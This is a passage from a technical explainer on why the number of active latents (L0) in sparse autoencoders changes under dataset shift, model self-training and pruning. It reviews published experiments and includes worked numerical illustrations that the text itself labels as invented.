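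$$q\,h + (1 - q)\,f$$

If the new text changes only $q$, the threshold separates the two kinds of token just as well as before, and the count changes because the content is different. The table below, which uses invented numbers, groups the latents of a 16,384-latent SAE by topic and gives the average number active in each group.

| Group | Latents | Web pages | Source code | Server logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
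| Grammar and style | 4,000 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| People and places | 4,000 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Programming | 2,000 | 2 | 35 | 10 |
| Everything else | 6,384 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 16,384 | 32 | 46 | 18 |

Each programming latent fires on 0.1% of tokens in web pages and 1.75% in source code, and this increase more than offsets the drop in active prose latents. Server logs also contain more programming concepts than web pages do, but too few to offset the drop, so the count falls to 18. Refitting the threshold to bring the count back to 32 would suppress real features on the code and add weak ones on the logs. *Sparse but Wrong* treats the correct L0 as specific to a training distribution, so there is no reason to expect the same L0 to be correct for all three kinds of text.

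Even a small false-positive rate $f$ matters because it applies to so many latents. If all 16,384 had an $f$ of 0.1%, about 16 of the 32 active latents on a typical token would be false positives. Data that doubled $f$ would add about 16 more, even if it contained no additional concepts.

**Activations the dictionary fits badly.** New text can contain things the SAE never learned a direction for, and further training of the model can rotate directions the SAE did learn. Suppose a concept adds a component of length 10 to the activation, exactly along the unit-length encoder weights of a latent with a threshold of 6 and no offset. The latent's pre-activation is 10, so it fires. If further training rotates the component by 60 degrees, the pre-activation drops to 5, which is below the threshold, and the latent no longer fires.

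What happens to the total depends on where the component now points. If no other latent is near, the count falls by one. But the rotated part still has a length of 8.7 at right angles to the old direction. If that part has a cosine of 0.3 with forty other latents, it adds 2.6 to each of their pre-activations, and forty latents with thresholds of 2 could all switch on in place of one. (The theory of mismatched dictionaries that Gupte and colleagues develop concerns reconstruction error, so it doesn't settle which of these happens.)

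A researcher can check for larger activations and a shifted mean without running the SAE, by comparing the average length and the mean vector of the activations on both datasets. It is harder to tell a change in content from a bad fit, because both change which latents fire.

### How far a change in scale could move the count

Gupte and colleagues give a simple model of the effect of scale in an appendix. They suppose that activations follow a normal distribution and that each round of training a model on its own text adds the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Instead of SAE latents, they use the principal components of the activations, which are the perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. If component $i$ starts with variance $\lambda_i$, then after $t$ rounds the probability that its value exceeds a fixed threshold $\tau$ in size is

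$$p_i^{(t)} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\lambda_i + t\sigma^2}}\right)$$

The variance grows with $t$, so the probability that a component exceeds the threshold rises every round. The average number of components over the threshold rises too, even if the directions stay the same.

The factor of two is there because the formula counts large negative values as well as large positive ones. SAE latents fire only on positive values, so a one-sided version is closer to an SAE. The following is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose each of 16,384 latents has normally distributed pre-activations with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, and all share a threshold $\theta$:

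$$\mathbb{E}[L_0] = 16{,}384 \times \Phi(-\theta/s)$$

For an average of 32 at $s = 1$, the threshold has to be 2.886. Keeping it there while $s$ changes gives these counts:

| Standard deviation | Mean count |
| --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 1.00 | 32 |
| 1.01 | 35 |
| 1.05 | 49 |
| 1.10 | 71 |
| 1.20 | 133 |

Increasing the standard deviation by 10% more than doubles the count, and reducing it by 10% cuts the count by two thirds. The count changes this much because the threshold is far out in the tail, where the normal distribution falls steeply. For small increases from the original standard deviation, each 1% adds about 9% to the count.

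A shifted mean can have an effect of similar size. If half the latents move up by half a standard deviation and the other half move down by the same amount, the average pre-activation over all latents stays at zero. But the firing rate of the first half rises more than fourfold, while that of the second half can't fall below zero, so the total count rises to about 73.

### Why real latents may respond differently

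A trained latent's pre-activations may fall into two groups, as in Rajamanoharan and colleagues' toy model, rather than follow a normal distribution. If the groups are far apart and the threshold lies between them, rescaling the pre-activations barely changes the count. For example, suppose each latent's concept is present on one token in 512, and its pre-activations have a mean of 10 when the concept is present, a mean of 0 when it is absent, and a standard deviation of 1 around each mean. With a threshold of 5, the average count is 32.00. Making every pre-activation 10% larger raises it to 32.04.

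The same 10% therefore gives 71 active latents or 32, depending on how many values lie near the threshold. The exponential distribution, which has a heavier tail than the normal (extreme values are more common), gives an intermediate count of 56.

Simon and colleagues found heavy tails in the activations of one layer of ESM3, a protein model. They projected the activations onto 5,000 random directions and recorded the largest of 100,000 values for each direction. The median of these maxima was 8.0 standard deviations, whereas a normal distribution would give about 4.3. Another layer of the same model was close to normal. The directions were not trained latents, but the result is a reason to distrust the normal formula even for an untrained encoder.

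The illustration also gives every latent the same spread and increases every spread by the same factor. Gupte and colleagues' model instead adds equal variance in every direction, which has proportionally more effect on directions that had little variance. They point out that equal variance growth cannot explain why fine-tuning the SAE narrowed the gap in L0 in their experiments, because it leaves the best linear dictionary unchanged.

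### TopK holds the count but not the selection

An SAE that keeps its TopK rule also keeps its count, but these changes in the data can affect which $k$ latents are active.

Simon and colleagues note that if all offsets are zero, rescaling a token multiplies every pre-activation by the same positive factor, which leaves their order unchanged. With nonzero offsets, the order can change. Suppose $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}$ is 2.0 for latent A, which has no offset, and 1.5 for latent B, which has an offset of 0.8. B ranks higher, at 2.3 to A's 2.0. Doubling the activation puts A ahead, at 4.0 to B's 3.8.

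When the mean is large, the latents most aligned with it have the highest pre-activations on almost every token, so the others are rarely selected. For an untrained SAE with 8,192 latents and $k = 64$, Simon and colleagues calculate that the share of latents that never fire approaches 99.2% as $\gamma$ grows. In that limit, L0 is exactly on target, but the same 64 latents fire on every token.

### What input normalisation removes

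Many SAE pipelines rescale activations before encoding them, which can keep changes in activation size from affecting the count. Whether this works depends largely on how the pipeline computes the scale.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues divide all activations by one constant, chosen so that the mean squared length on the training data is one. This makes training settings easier to reuse across models and layers. If the threshold and the constant both stay fixed, the number of active features can still change on new data, because activations that are 10% longer before the division are still 10% longer after it. Computing a new constant on the new data removes the average difference in size.

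Normalising each token separately goes further because it gives every token the same length. The benefit depends on how much the lengths varied originally. Simon and colleagues found that such a step raised $\gamma$ by a median factor of 5.3 across the layers of DINOv3-7B, a vision model whose tokens differ greatly in length, by 2.5 in GPT-2, and by only 1.1 in ESM3.

Normalising each token's activation to unit length can also change the count. Take an SAE with three latents along three perpendicular axes, with thresholds of 0.5 and no offsets. An activation of (3, 4, 0) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0), so two latents fire. If the next text adds a strong third concept, the activation is (3, 4, 12), which has length 13 and becomes (0.23, 0.31, 0.92), so only one latent fires. The count falls even though the activation contains one more concept and the original two are as strong as before.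 Without normalisation, and with thresholds of 2.5 (0.5 times the original length of 5), the count would rise from two to three.

Neither method removes a shifted mean, because the mean has a direction as well as a length. At a middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of an ordinary TopK SAE's latents were dead by the end of training. When Simon and colleagues normalised each token, about 20% were still dead, whereas subtracting the mean activation kept the share near zero. Normalisation also doesn't correct for changes in how often concepts occur, or for a poor fit between the activations and the dictionary.

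The SAE's own offsets complicate matters. Rajamanoharan and colleagues subtract the decoder offset from each activation before encoding it. Suppose that offset equals the old mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and the activations then grow by a factor $c$. The encoder receives

$$c\,\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu} = c\,(\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu}) + (c - 1)\,\boldsymbol{\mu}$$

so a pure change of scale has turned into a change of scale plus a shifted mean. If $\gamma$ is 8, growth of 10% leaves a constant vector 0.8 times as long as a token's typical distance from the mean. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the leftover is only 0.05 times as long. Multiplying every threshold by $c$ will not undo this, and the encoder's offsets don't grow with the activations either. Dividing the activations by $c$ before subtracting anything does undo it, since it gives the SAE the inputs it had before.

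### A few very long activations

In many language models, the token that marks the beginning of a text has an activation vector many times longer than an ordinary token's, and a few other tokens, such as the first line break, can have similarly long ones. These tokens are rare, but the average number of active features per token includes their counts in full.

Imagine texts of 128 tokens in which 127 ordinary tokens have 32 active latents each and the start token has 3,000. (The numbers are invented.) The average is

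$$\frac{127 \times 32 + 3{,}000}{128} \approx 55$$

although nothing has happened to 127 tokens out of 128. With texts of 1,024 tokens, the same SAE on the same model would average 35. A researcher comparing the two figures might conclude that longer texts have sparser activations. The median count is 32 in both cases.

Start tokens can have very few active latents, or very many if the SAE has not learned to represent them, either because its training data left them out or because the model has changed since the SAE was trained. Rajamanoharan and colleagues exclude padding, start and end tokens from their measurements. Gupte and colleagues do the same, and measure L0 on sequences of 128 tokens. Excluding tokens by type does not remove ordinary line breaks whose activations have a large norm.

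Activation vectors with large norms can cause larger errors if they are included in the data used to fit the threshold. With $k = 32$, BatchTopK keeps 131,072 values from a batch of 4,096 tokens. If 32 of those tokens are start tokens with 3,000 values each above the cutoff, they account for 96,000 of the values kept, which leaves an average of fewer than nine for each of the other tokens. The fitted threshold would then be far too high for ordinary text.

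Start tokens can distort a normalisation constant in the same way. If one token in 128 has an activation 50 times as long as the others, its squared length is 2,500 times theirs, which raises the root-mean-square length of the whole set to about 4.5 times that of an ordinary token. A pipeline that includes start tokens when it computes the constant will therefore make ordinary activations about 4.5 times smaller than a pipeline that excludes start tokens. An SAE trained with one constant and run with the other would give the wrong count on every token, even on its own training data.

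## How large are the measured departures?

In theory, a 10% increase in activations can leave the average number of active latents at 32 or raise it to 71, depending on how many pre-activations lie near the threshold. The measured changes with exact figures are more modest. Two SAEs trained on different kinds of text each had about 20–25% more active latents when researchers swapped their test data. The count also rose in the best-controlled experiment on changed models, but those results are presented as curves rather than tables. Some counts for pruned models have no baseline.

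### Chat data and web text

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on the same model and tested each on both training datasets. The activations came from the residual stream just before layer 13 of 24 in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small open chat model. They trained one SAE on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and the other on the Pile. Both are ReLU SAEs with 32,768 latents, each trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings.

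| SAE trained on | Tested on | L0 | Explained variance | Added prediction loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 0.390 |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 0.616 |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 0.280 |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 0.502 |

(Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. The last column is the increase in the model's next-token prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activation.)

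The chat-trained SAE had 14 more active latents on the Pile than on chat data, a rise of 25%. The Pile-trained SAE had 12 more on chat data than on the Pile, a rise of 19%. Each SAE had its higher count on the text it hadn't trained on, which wouldn't happen if conversations simply contained more concepts than web text. Averaged over the two SAEs, the count is 66 on chat data and 67 on the Pile, so neither kind of text is much richer than the other. The average is 60 on the kind of text the SAE trained on and 73 on the other kind.

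The extra latents didn't improve the reconstruction. Explained variance fell by seven points for the chat-trained SAE and by more than five for the Pile-trained one. On chat data, the Pile-trained SAE used 18 more latents than the chat-trained one but explained less variance. These results are consistent with the dictionary fitting the new text badly, so that several weak latents replace one strong one. The L1 penalty may also contribute, because it keeps latent values down only on the training text.

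A ReLU SAE's only cut-off is zero, so neither SAE had a threshold fitted on one kind of text that could be wrong for the other. The encoder offsets act like thresholds, but they are trained along with all the other weights. The two rises therefore measure how far a frozen encoder's count can move on new text. They are not estimates for a BatchTopK or JumpReLU SAE, which could gain fewer active latents because its threshold removes weak values, or more if many pre-activations lie just below that threshold.

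Kissane and colleagues averaged these figures over 20 random examples of 2,048 tokens each, about 41,000 tokens, and didn't report how much the examples differed. If the average count varied between examples with a standard deviation of 10 (an invented figure), the difference between two averages of 20 examples would have a standard error of about 3.2, and the measured rises would be roughly four times that. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rises, but the percentages are approximate.

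They also trained only one SAE on each dataset for this model. Some idea of how much the count varies between SAEs comes from two more that they trained on the base version of Qwen, before its chat tuning, with the same tokens and settings. On their own training text these had 54 active latents for chat data and 56 for the Pile, which is 5% and 11% below the SAEs for the chat model. (These were new SAEs. Kissane and others studied the transfer of a finished SAE from a base model to a chat model in separate work.)

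Kissane and colleagues formatted every Pile text as a user message in Qwen's chat template. This probably made the shift smaller, because both SAEs were trained on the template's special tokens. For an SAE trained on plain web pages, both the template and the conversational text would be new.

The study mainly examined refusal. It defined the refusal direction as the average difference between the model's activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions, then tested how well each SAE's latents could reconstruct it. The Pile-trained SAE needed more than 32 latents to do better than a single latent of the chat-trained SAE. An SAE trained on the base model with chat data also reconstructed the direction more faithfully than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. For this direction, the choice of training text therefore mattered more than the choice of model version.

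### A model trained on its own output

In the five-round self-training experiment by Gupte and colleagues, the model generates about 5.1 million tokens per round and then trains only on them, for one pass. Each text starts from a single start token, and the sampling can still pick the model's less likely words. The control trains on the same number of tokens from the Pile, with a fresh slice every round. The L0 figures use 32,000 test passages, or about 4.1 million tokens.

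For every measure $m$, such as L0 or reconstruction error, they define the damage after round $t$ as

$$\text{Damage}_m^{(t)} = s_m\left[m_{\text{control}}^{(t)} - m_{\text{self}}^{(t)}\right]$$

where $s_m$ is $+1$ if higher values are better and $-1$ if lower values are better. Since researchers normally prefer a lower L0, damage in L0 is the self-trained model's count minus the control's. It is zero at the start because both models are then the same.

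The departure from the target can include more than damage, which is the increase over the control. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an SAE has 32 active latents on the original model, 35 on the control after five rounds, and 44 on the self-trained model. The count has risen by 12, of which 9 is damage and 3 comes from further training itself. Someone who applies an old SAE to an updated model has to deal with all 12.

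The Pythia-160M control's perplexity on held-out text, a measure of prediction error, rose from 23.2 to about 30 in the first few rounds and then levelled off. The self-trained Pythia ended with 2.13 times the control's perplexity, and the self-trained Gemma-2-2B with 1.46 times. Both self-trained models were badly degraded, so the results shouldn't be read as typical of ordinary fine-tuning.

Gupte and colleagues plot the damage in L0 and describe its direction and relative size, so the table below has no percentages.

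| Model and layer | SAE | L0 damage with the original SAE | After fine-tuning the SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 of 12 | BatchTopK with 4,096, 16,384 or 65,536 latents | Grows steadily at every width | Much smaller |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | Matryoshka-BatchTopK, 16,384 latents | Grows steadily | Much smaller |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | JumpReLU, 16,384 latents | Grows steadily | Smaller, but with the most left over |
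| Gemma-2-2B, layer 5 | JumpReLU, 16,384 latents | Little change | Little change |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | JumpReLU, 16,384 latents | Moderate | Nearly gone |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | JumpReLU, 16,384 latents | Large and growing | Small remainder |

The gap between the two models in the BatchTopK rows implies that a fixed threshold was in use, because the batch rule would have held the average number of active latents at $k$ for both. The three architectures had similar trends, so learning a separate threshold for each latent, as JumpReLU does, did not prevent such a gap.

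Of the three widths, the SAE with 65,536 latents degraded most. If we assume all three had the same target L0, the widest had about 16 times as many inactive latents as the narrowest, so more of them were probably close to the threshold. But the widest SAE also lost the most reconstruction quality, so a worse fit between its directions and the new activations could explain the result just as well.

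In Gemma-2-2B, the damage increased with depth. Gupte and colleagues suggest that early layers represent the form of the text, which differs little between human and machine writing, while later layers represent meaning, which narrows as a model trains on its own output. They didn't test this. A simpler possibility is that changes accumulate from one layer to the next.

The test set is large, so sampling error in L0 is small, but each series of models comes from a single training run, and the error bars cover only repeated fine-tuning of the SAEs. Comparing effect sizes between Pythia and Gemma is also risky, because Gemma was trained at lower numerical precision, which can round very small updates to zero.

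### What fine-tuning the SAE repaired

After each round, Gupte and colleagues also continued training the original SAE on the new activations, separately for the self-trained model and the control. They did this to find out whether the old SAE was out of date or the new activations were harder to describe.

They formalise the distinction for a simple linear autoencoder. For each model, let $\mathcal{L}^{\text{frozen}}$ be the reconstruction error of the old dictionary and $\mathcal{L}^{\text{adapted}}$ the error of the best possible dictionary of the same size. The difference is the cost of keeping the old one:

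$$S = \mathcal{L}^{\text{frozen}} - \mathcal{L}^{\text{adapted}} \geq 0$$

If $D$ is the self-trained model's error minus the control's, then

$$D^{\text{frozen}} - D^{\text{adapted}} = S_{\text{self}} - S_{\text{control}}$$

Adapting the dictionary removes the part of the gap caused by the old dictionary's worse fit. The rest remains because the activations are harder to reconstruct with any dictionary of that size.

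Fine-tuning removed most of the gap in reconstruction error and explained variance in Pythia-160M, and nearly all of it at every layer tested in Gemma-2-2B, so the old dictionary caused most of that gap. The gap in L0 also shrank substantially but didn't always close, and in Pythia the JumpReLU SAE had the largest remaining gap. The linear model doesn't explain the L0 results because it has no threshold.

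The paper doesn't explain the remaining gap, but it may come from a difference between the two training methods. Fine-tuning a BatchTopK SAE keeps selecting $k \times n$ values per batch, so a threshold refitted along the way would bring the count back towards $k$. A JumpReLU SAE trained with the usual penalty has no such target, so its thresholds can settle at a different L0 on changed activations. Alternatively, the thresholds may still have been moving when fine-tuning stopped. Longer fine-tuning would distinguish these explanations, because it would eventually close the gap only if the thresholds were still moving.

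Better reconstruction did not always come with equally useful latents. Gupte and colleagues measured usefulness with sparse probing, in which a simple classifier tries to solve a task using the values of only a few latents. They used 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a person's profession, the language of a text or the topic of a news story. For each task, they picked the one, two or five latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, and compared a classifier that used only those latents with one that used them all.

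For Pythia-160M, classifiers that used only a few latents got worse over the rounds, and those that used a single latent worsened the most. Fine-tuning the SAE didn't fix this. Classifiers that used all the latents stayed close to the control throughout, so the information was still in the SAE's output but was spread across more latents.

A rotation shows how this can happen without any loss in reconstruction. Suppose two latents have perpendicular decoder directions, and only the first carries the signal for a task. Replace the two directions with another perpendicular pair in the same plane, turned by 45 degrees. The pair can reconstruct the same activations as before, and a classifier that reads both latents loses nothing. But each latent now carries only about 0.71 of the signal, mixed with whatever the other one represented. (This is an argument about linear autoencoders, where latents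 can be negative. It shows that such spreading is possible, not that fine-tuning an SAE must cause it.)

In Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, the clearest loss in sparse probing was at the middle layer, and fine-tuning repaired most of it. The late layer, where L0 changed the most, showed no consistent trend in probing. The size of a change in L0 is therefore a poor guide to how much the individual latents have degraded.

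### Pruned models

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero to reduce the compute needed to run it. This changes the model's activations without any new training. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half the attention and MLP weights of Gemma-2-2B. (An MLP is the part of each layer that processes every token separately.) They used Wanda, which ranks each weight by its size times the typical size of its input. At layer 12 of the pruned model, they compared the original JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection, with copies that had lost 25% or 50% of their own weights, and with new SAEs trained on the pruned model.

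| SAE, run on the pruned model | L0, attention output | L0, MLP output | L0, residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 89.0 | 127.7 | 82.4 |
| Original, 25% of its weights removed | 95.8 | 90.3 | 89.4 |
| Original, 50% of its weights removed | 88.9 | 62.0 | 86.7 |
| Newly trained | 2,835 | 4,514 | 4,659 |

These figures don't show the effect of pruning the model, because the study doesn't report the original SAEs' counts on the unpruned model. The 82.4 for the residual stream could be a rise, a fall or no change. The 127.7 also isn't comparable with the figures below it, because the model's prediction loss without any SAE was 5.06 in that measurement and 3.13 in the others for MLP output, so something else in the set-up must have differed.

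The second and third rows show the effect of changing the encoder while the thresholds apparently stay the same. Removing a quarter of the SAE's weights raised the count by 9% in the residual stream and 8% at the attention output, because some of the removed weights had been lowering pre-activations. At the MLP output, increasing the share of weights removed from 25% to 50% cut the count by 31%.

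The new SAEs weren't sparse. In the residual stream, the new SAE had 57 times as many active latents as the original, and 81% of its latents fired on more than a tenth of the tokens, compared with 0.2% in the original. It explained 88.3% of the variance, compared with 86.7% for the original. Gupte and colleagues conclude from all their tests that training a new SAE for a pruned model is often unnecessary. Their evidence for the original SAE is reasonably good, but results from a new SAE with more than 4,000 active latents are weak evidence of what a sparse one could do. They had followed the original training settings closely, so reusing those settings doesn't guarantee the same number of active latents.

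A larger study of pruning leaves the count out. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, kept existing SAEs fixed and pruned four language models by three methods. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights whatever their inputs. Wanda takes the inputs into account, and SparseGPT tries to keep each layer's output as close as possible to the original. With half the weights gone, the average explained variance across layers was as follows:

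| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 88.1% | 79.3% | 86.3% | 84.7% |
| Pythia-70M | 94.8% | 55.9% | 87.1% | 90.3% |

Two pruned models with the same number of weights removed can thus present an SAE with very different shifts. The damage also depends on depth. Gupte and colleagues found the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B most sensitive to pruning on average over all methods and measures, whereas in the self-training experiment the late layer suffered most. (Even within the pruning study there are exceptions. Under magnitude pruning, explained variance fell by 13% in late layers and 11% in middle ones.)

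Their theory explains the order of the methods by the average squared change that pruning makes to a layer's output:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[\|\Delta\mathbf{W}\,\mathbf{x}_{\text{in}}\|^2\right]$$

where $\Delta\mathbf{W}$ is the change in the weights and $\mathbf{x}_{\text{in}}$ is the layer's input. At 50% pruning of Gemma-2-2B, magnitude pruning had roughly twice the $\varepsilon^2$ of the other two methods. From $\varepsilon^2$ they derive an upper limit on the SAE's new reconstruction error.

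The derivation assumes that a small change in the activation can cause only a proportionally small change in the SAE's output. This holds for ReLU but not for JumpReLU, which the Gemma SAEs use. If a latent's threshold is 2.00 and its pre-activation rises from 1.99 to 2.01, its output jumps from 0 to 2.01. The limit therefore doesn't account for threshold crossings, which are what change L0. Both pruning studies used SAEBench, which also computes L0, so running it on the original and pruned models with the same SAE would provide the missing comparison.

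### How much of the change is due to the threshold?

Isolating the threshold's effect would take three measurements with the same encoder and decoder: the count on the original data, the count on the new data with the old threshold, and the reconstruction on the new data with a refitted threshold. None of the experiments above includes the third measurement. The self-training experiment comes closest, because its first set of results keeps the SAE's weights and thresholds fixed. The rise in L0 in those results could still come from larger activations, a shifted mean or a poor fit. Fine-tuning then changes the weights along with the thresholds.

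The table lists these results with two discussed earlier: the counts that Luo and colleagues measured with no shift, and the results of the typo experiment by Suresh and colleagues.

| Study | Kind of shift | Activation rule | Change in L0 | What the result mixes together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luo and colleagues | None | BatchTopK-based, fixed threshold | −5% to +13% from target | Errors in fitting the threshold and differences in architecture |
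| Kissane and colleagues | Chat data to the Pile | ReLU | +25% | New content and poor fit; no fitted threshold |
| Kissane and colleagues | The Pile to chat data | ReLU | +19% | New content and poor fit; no fitted threshold |
| Suresh and colleagues | Typos in every word | ReLU | Nearly +30% in distinct latents per input; not a change in L0 | New content and poor fit; no fitted threshold |
| Gupte and colleagues, self-training | Changed model, SAE frozen | BatchTopK, Matryoshka-BatchTopK, JumpReLU | Growing gap to the control in Pythia; from little to large by layer in Gemma | Fixed threshold, changed activations and poor fit |
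| Gupte and colleagues, self-training | Changed model, SAE fine-tuned | Same | Gap mostly closed; largest remainder in Pythia for JumpReLU | New thresholds and new weights |
| Gupte and colleagues, pruning with Wanda | Pruned model, SAE frozen | JumpReLU | Unknown; no count for the unpruned model | Fixed threshold, changed activations and poor fit |
| Gupte and colleagues, three pruning methods | Pruned model, SAE frozen | Existing public SAEs, including JumpReLU | Not reported | Fixed SAE and changed activations |

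## If the count changes, are the right features still active?

Kissane and colleagues' chat-trained SAE had 57 active latents on chat data and 71 on the Pile. The Pile may contain more of the concepts that the SAE has latents for, in which case the extra 14 latents are correctly active. Or weak scores may pass the cutoff on tokens that don't contain the latents' concepts. Similarly, a lower count could mean that the new text contains fewer of these concepts or that the SAE misses more of them.

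A single latent's firing rate is $q\,h + (1 - q)\,f$, where $q$ is the concept's frequency, $h$ is the rate at which the latent fires when the concept is present, and $f$ is its false-positive rate. The firing rate can rise because the concept has become more common or because false positives have. L0 measures only the total across thousands of latents, so it can't distinguish these causes. It can even stay the same while individual latents become less accurate.

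Take two latents and 10,000 tokens each of old and new text, with each latent's concept present on 100 tokens of either text. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Correct activations | False activations | Missed tokens | Total activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latent A, old text | 95 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| Latent B, old text | 95 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| Latent A, new text | 98 | 52 | 2 | 150 |
| Latent B, new text | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

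Together, the two latents fire 200 times on each text, so they add the same 0.02 to the average count. But a third of latent A's activations are now false, and latent B misses half of the tokens that contain its concept. A shifted mean could cause this by raising A's pre-activations and lowering B's.

Latents also activate wrongly, or fail to activate, on the SAE's own training data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used their synthetic benchmark to score each latent on precision, the share of its activations that are correct, and recall, the share of its feature's appearances that activate it. SAEs trained with a higher L0 had higher recall and lower precision. The F1 score, which combines the two, peaked at about 0.88 for the best type of SAE, while ordinary classifiers trained with labels averaged 0.97. False activations on new data are therefore hard to interpret without the rate of false activations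 on the training data.

### Firing rates, latent by latent

The easiest test is to compute every latent's firing rate on both datasets and see which latents account for the change in L0. If the text is source code and most of the rise comes from programming latents, the first reading is plausible. A small rise in thousands of latents with unrelated topics fits the second reading better. The test would also show the opposite changes in latents A and B.

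A few latents can account for much of the count. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that in an SAE with about 131,000 latents, fewer than 0.06% were active on more than a tenth of tokens, and that these tended to be harder to interpret. Yet 0.06% is about 78 latents, which would add nearly 8 to L0 if each were active on exactly a tenth of tokens.

Measured firing rates for rare latents are noisy. Suppose each of 16,384 latents fires on one token in 512, and the rates are measured on two samples of 41,000 tokens from the same text. Each latent fires about 80 times per sample, give or take 9. The absolute differences between the two sets of rates add up to about 4 activations per token, even though the true rates are the same. When comparing old text with new, a second sample of the old text would show how much of the measured difference is noise.

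The larger weakness of this test is that a rate can rise because either $q$ or $f$ rose. For example, a programming latent may fire more often on source code because it is detecting more programming or because it is responding to every bracket.

An SAE can also activate the wrong latents on new text when concepts appear in new combinations, even if each concept is as common as before. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a toy example with three concepts. The training data pair the first concept with the second and the second with the third, while the test data pair the first with the third. Even SAEs trained on the true latent values failed to reconstruct the new pair. Sparse coding, which searches for the best few latents separately for each input instead of using a one-pass encoder, recovered all three concepts.

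### Activations just above the threshold

If noise has crossed the threshold, many of the new activations should lie just above it. In the earlier illustration with two well-separated groups, pre-activations averaged 10 when the concept was present and 0 when it was absent, and the threshold was 5. If new text raises every pre-activation by 2, the number of active features rises from 32 to 54. About 40% of the active values then lie between 5 and 6, compared with almost none before.

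The test fails if the pre-activations have no gap between the two groups. With exponential pre-activations, a 10% increase in scale raises the count from 32 to 56, but the share of active values within 0.5 of the threshold falls slightly, from 39% to 37%. An exponential tail has the same shape above any threshold, so the 24 extra activations are spread over the whole range, as the original 32 are.

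Weak activations can also be real. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made each feature's strength vary more between appearances, F1 fell for every type of SAE. They explain that weak appearances of a feature are hard to distinguish from interference between overlapping directions. If many activations fall just above the threshold, they are worth examining, but discarding them all would remove real ones too.

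### Do the marginal latents improve the reconstruction?

Another test is to switch off one marginal latent at a time and measure how much the reconstruction error grows. If the latent's value is $f_i$, its decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ has length 1, and $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the error with the latent on, the squared error grows by

$$f_i^2 + 2 f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e})$$

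With $f_i = 0.6$ and $\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e} = 0.1$, this is 0.48, so the latent improves the reconstruction. If $\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}$ is −0.4, the result is −0.12, and the reconstruction would be better without the latent. Removing a latent improves the reconstruction whenever the latent overshoots by more than half its activation.

Training a JumpReLU SAE sets each threshold at the point where a borderline activation improves the reconstruction by $\lambda$ on average. If borderline activations on the new text improve it by much less than $\lambda$, the thresholds are too low for that text by the standard used in training. BatchTopK has no $\lambda$, so its borderline activations on the new text have to be compared with those on the old data.

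A latent can improve the reconstruction even when its concept is absent, because its direction may overlap with something else in the activation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained several types of SAE on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data. A TopK SAE with $k = 20$ and a BatchTopK SAE with $k = 100$ both explained about 89% of the variance. But the average cosine between each true feature and the closest learned direction was 0.64 for the TopK SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. So this test can show that a latent's activation doesn't help the reconstruction, but when it does help, the latent may still be the wrong one.

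### Labelled examples

The most direct evidence is a set of labels showing which tokens in the new text contain a concept. With these, one can count $h$ and $f$ for the concept's latent. These two rates are safer to compare across datasets than precision, which also depends on how common the concept is. A latent with $h = 90\%$ and $f = 0.1\%$ has a precision of 90% if its concept is on one token in 100, but only 47% if it is on one in 1,000.

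The same labels can show whether the threshold is the problem. If the latent's pre-activations are still higher on tokens with the concept than on tokens without it, a different threshold would separate the two groups, but no threshold will if their pre-activations overlap heavily.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examines why classifiers built on SAE latents did badly on shifted data. One possible reason was that they relied on latents only accidentally related to the task. The researchers had a language model rank the latents by relevance, based on descriptions of what each one responds to, and kept only the top few. This improved performance slightly, but by much less than it had dropped between the original and the shifted data. In at least one case, the latent itself did not generalize to the new data.

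*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested latents that detect whether a question can be answered, and its comparisons used pre-activations, so the SAE's own threshold didn't decide the outcome. Several latents did well on a set of equations, a few did well on two other datasets, and performance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was poor. Using several latents together improved results on the original data but did no better on the new datasets than the best single latent. (A classifier fitted on old data has a cutoff of its own, which may also be wrong for new data.)

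Few of an SAE's thousands of latents have labelled data, so Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, have a language model write new examples. They show it 15 snippets on which a latent fires, ask for ten similar texts, and measure the share that activate the latent. In one large SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 of the latents they tested scored at least 0.9 for interpretability. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of their new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges, who didn't know which texts were which, found 79% of the texts that had failed to activate their latent indistinguishable from the real snippets, compared with 83% for real snippets, so the quality of the texts doesn't explain the failures.

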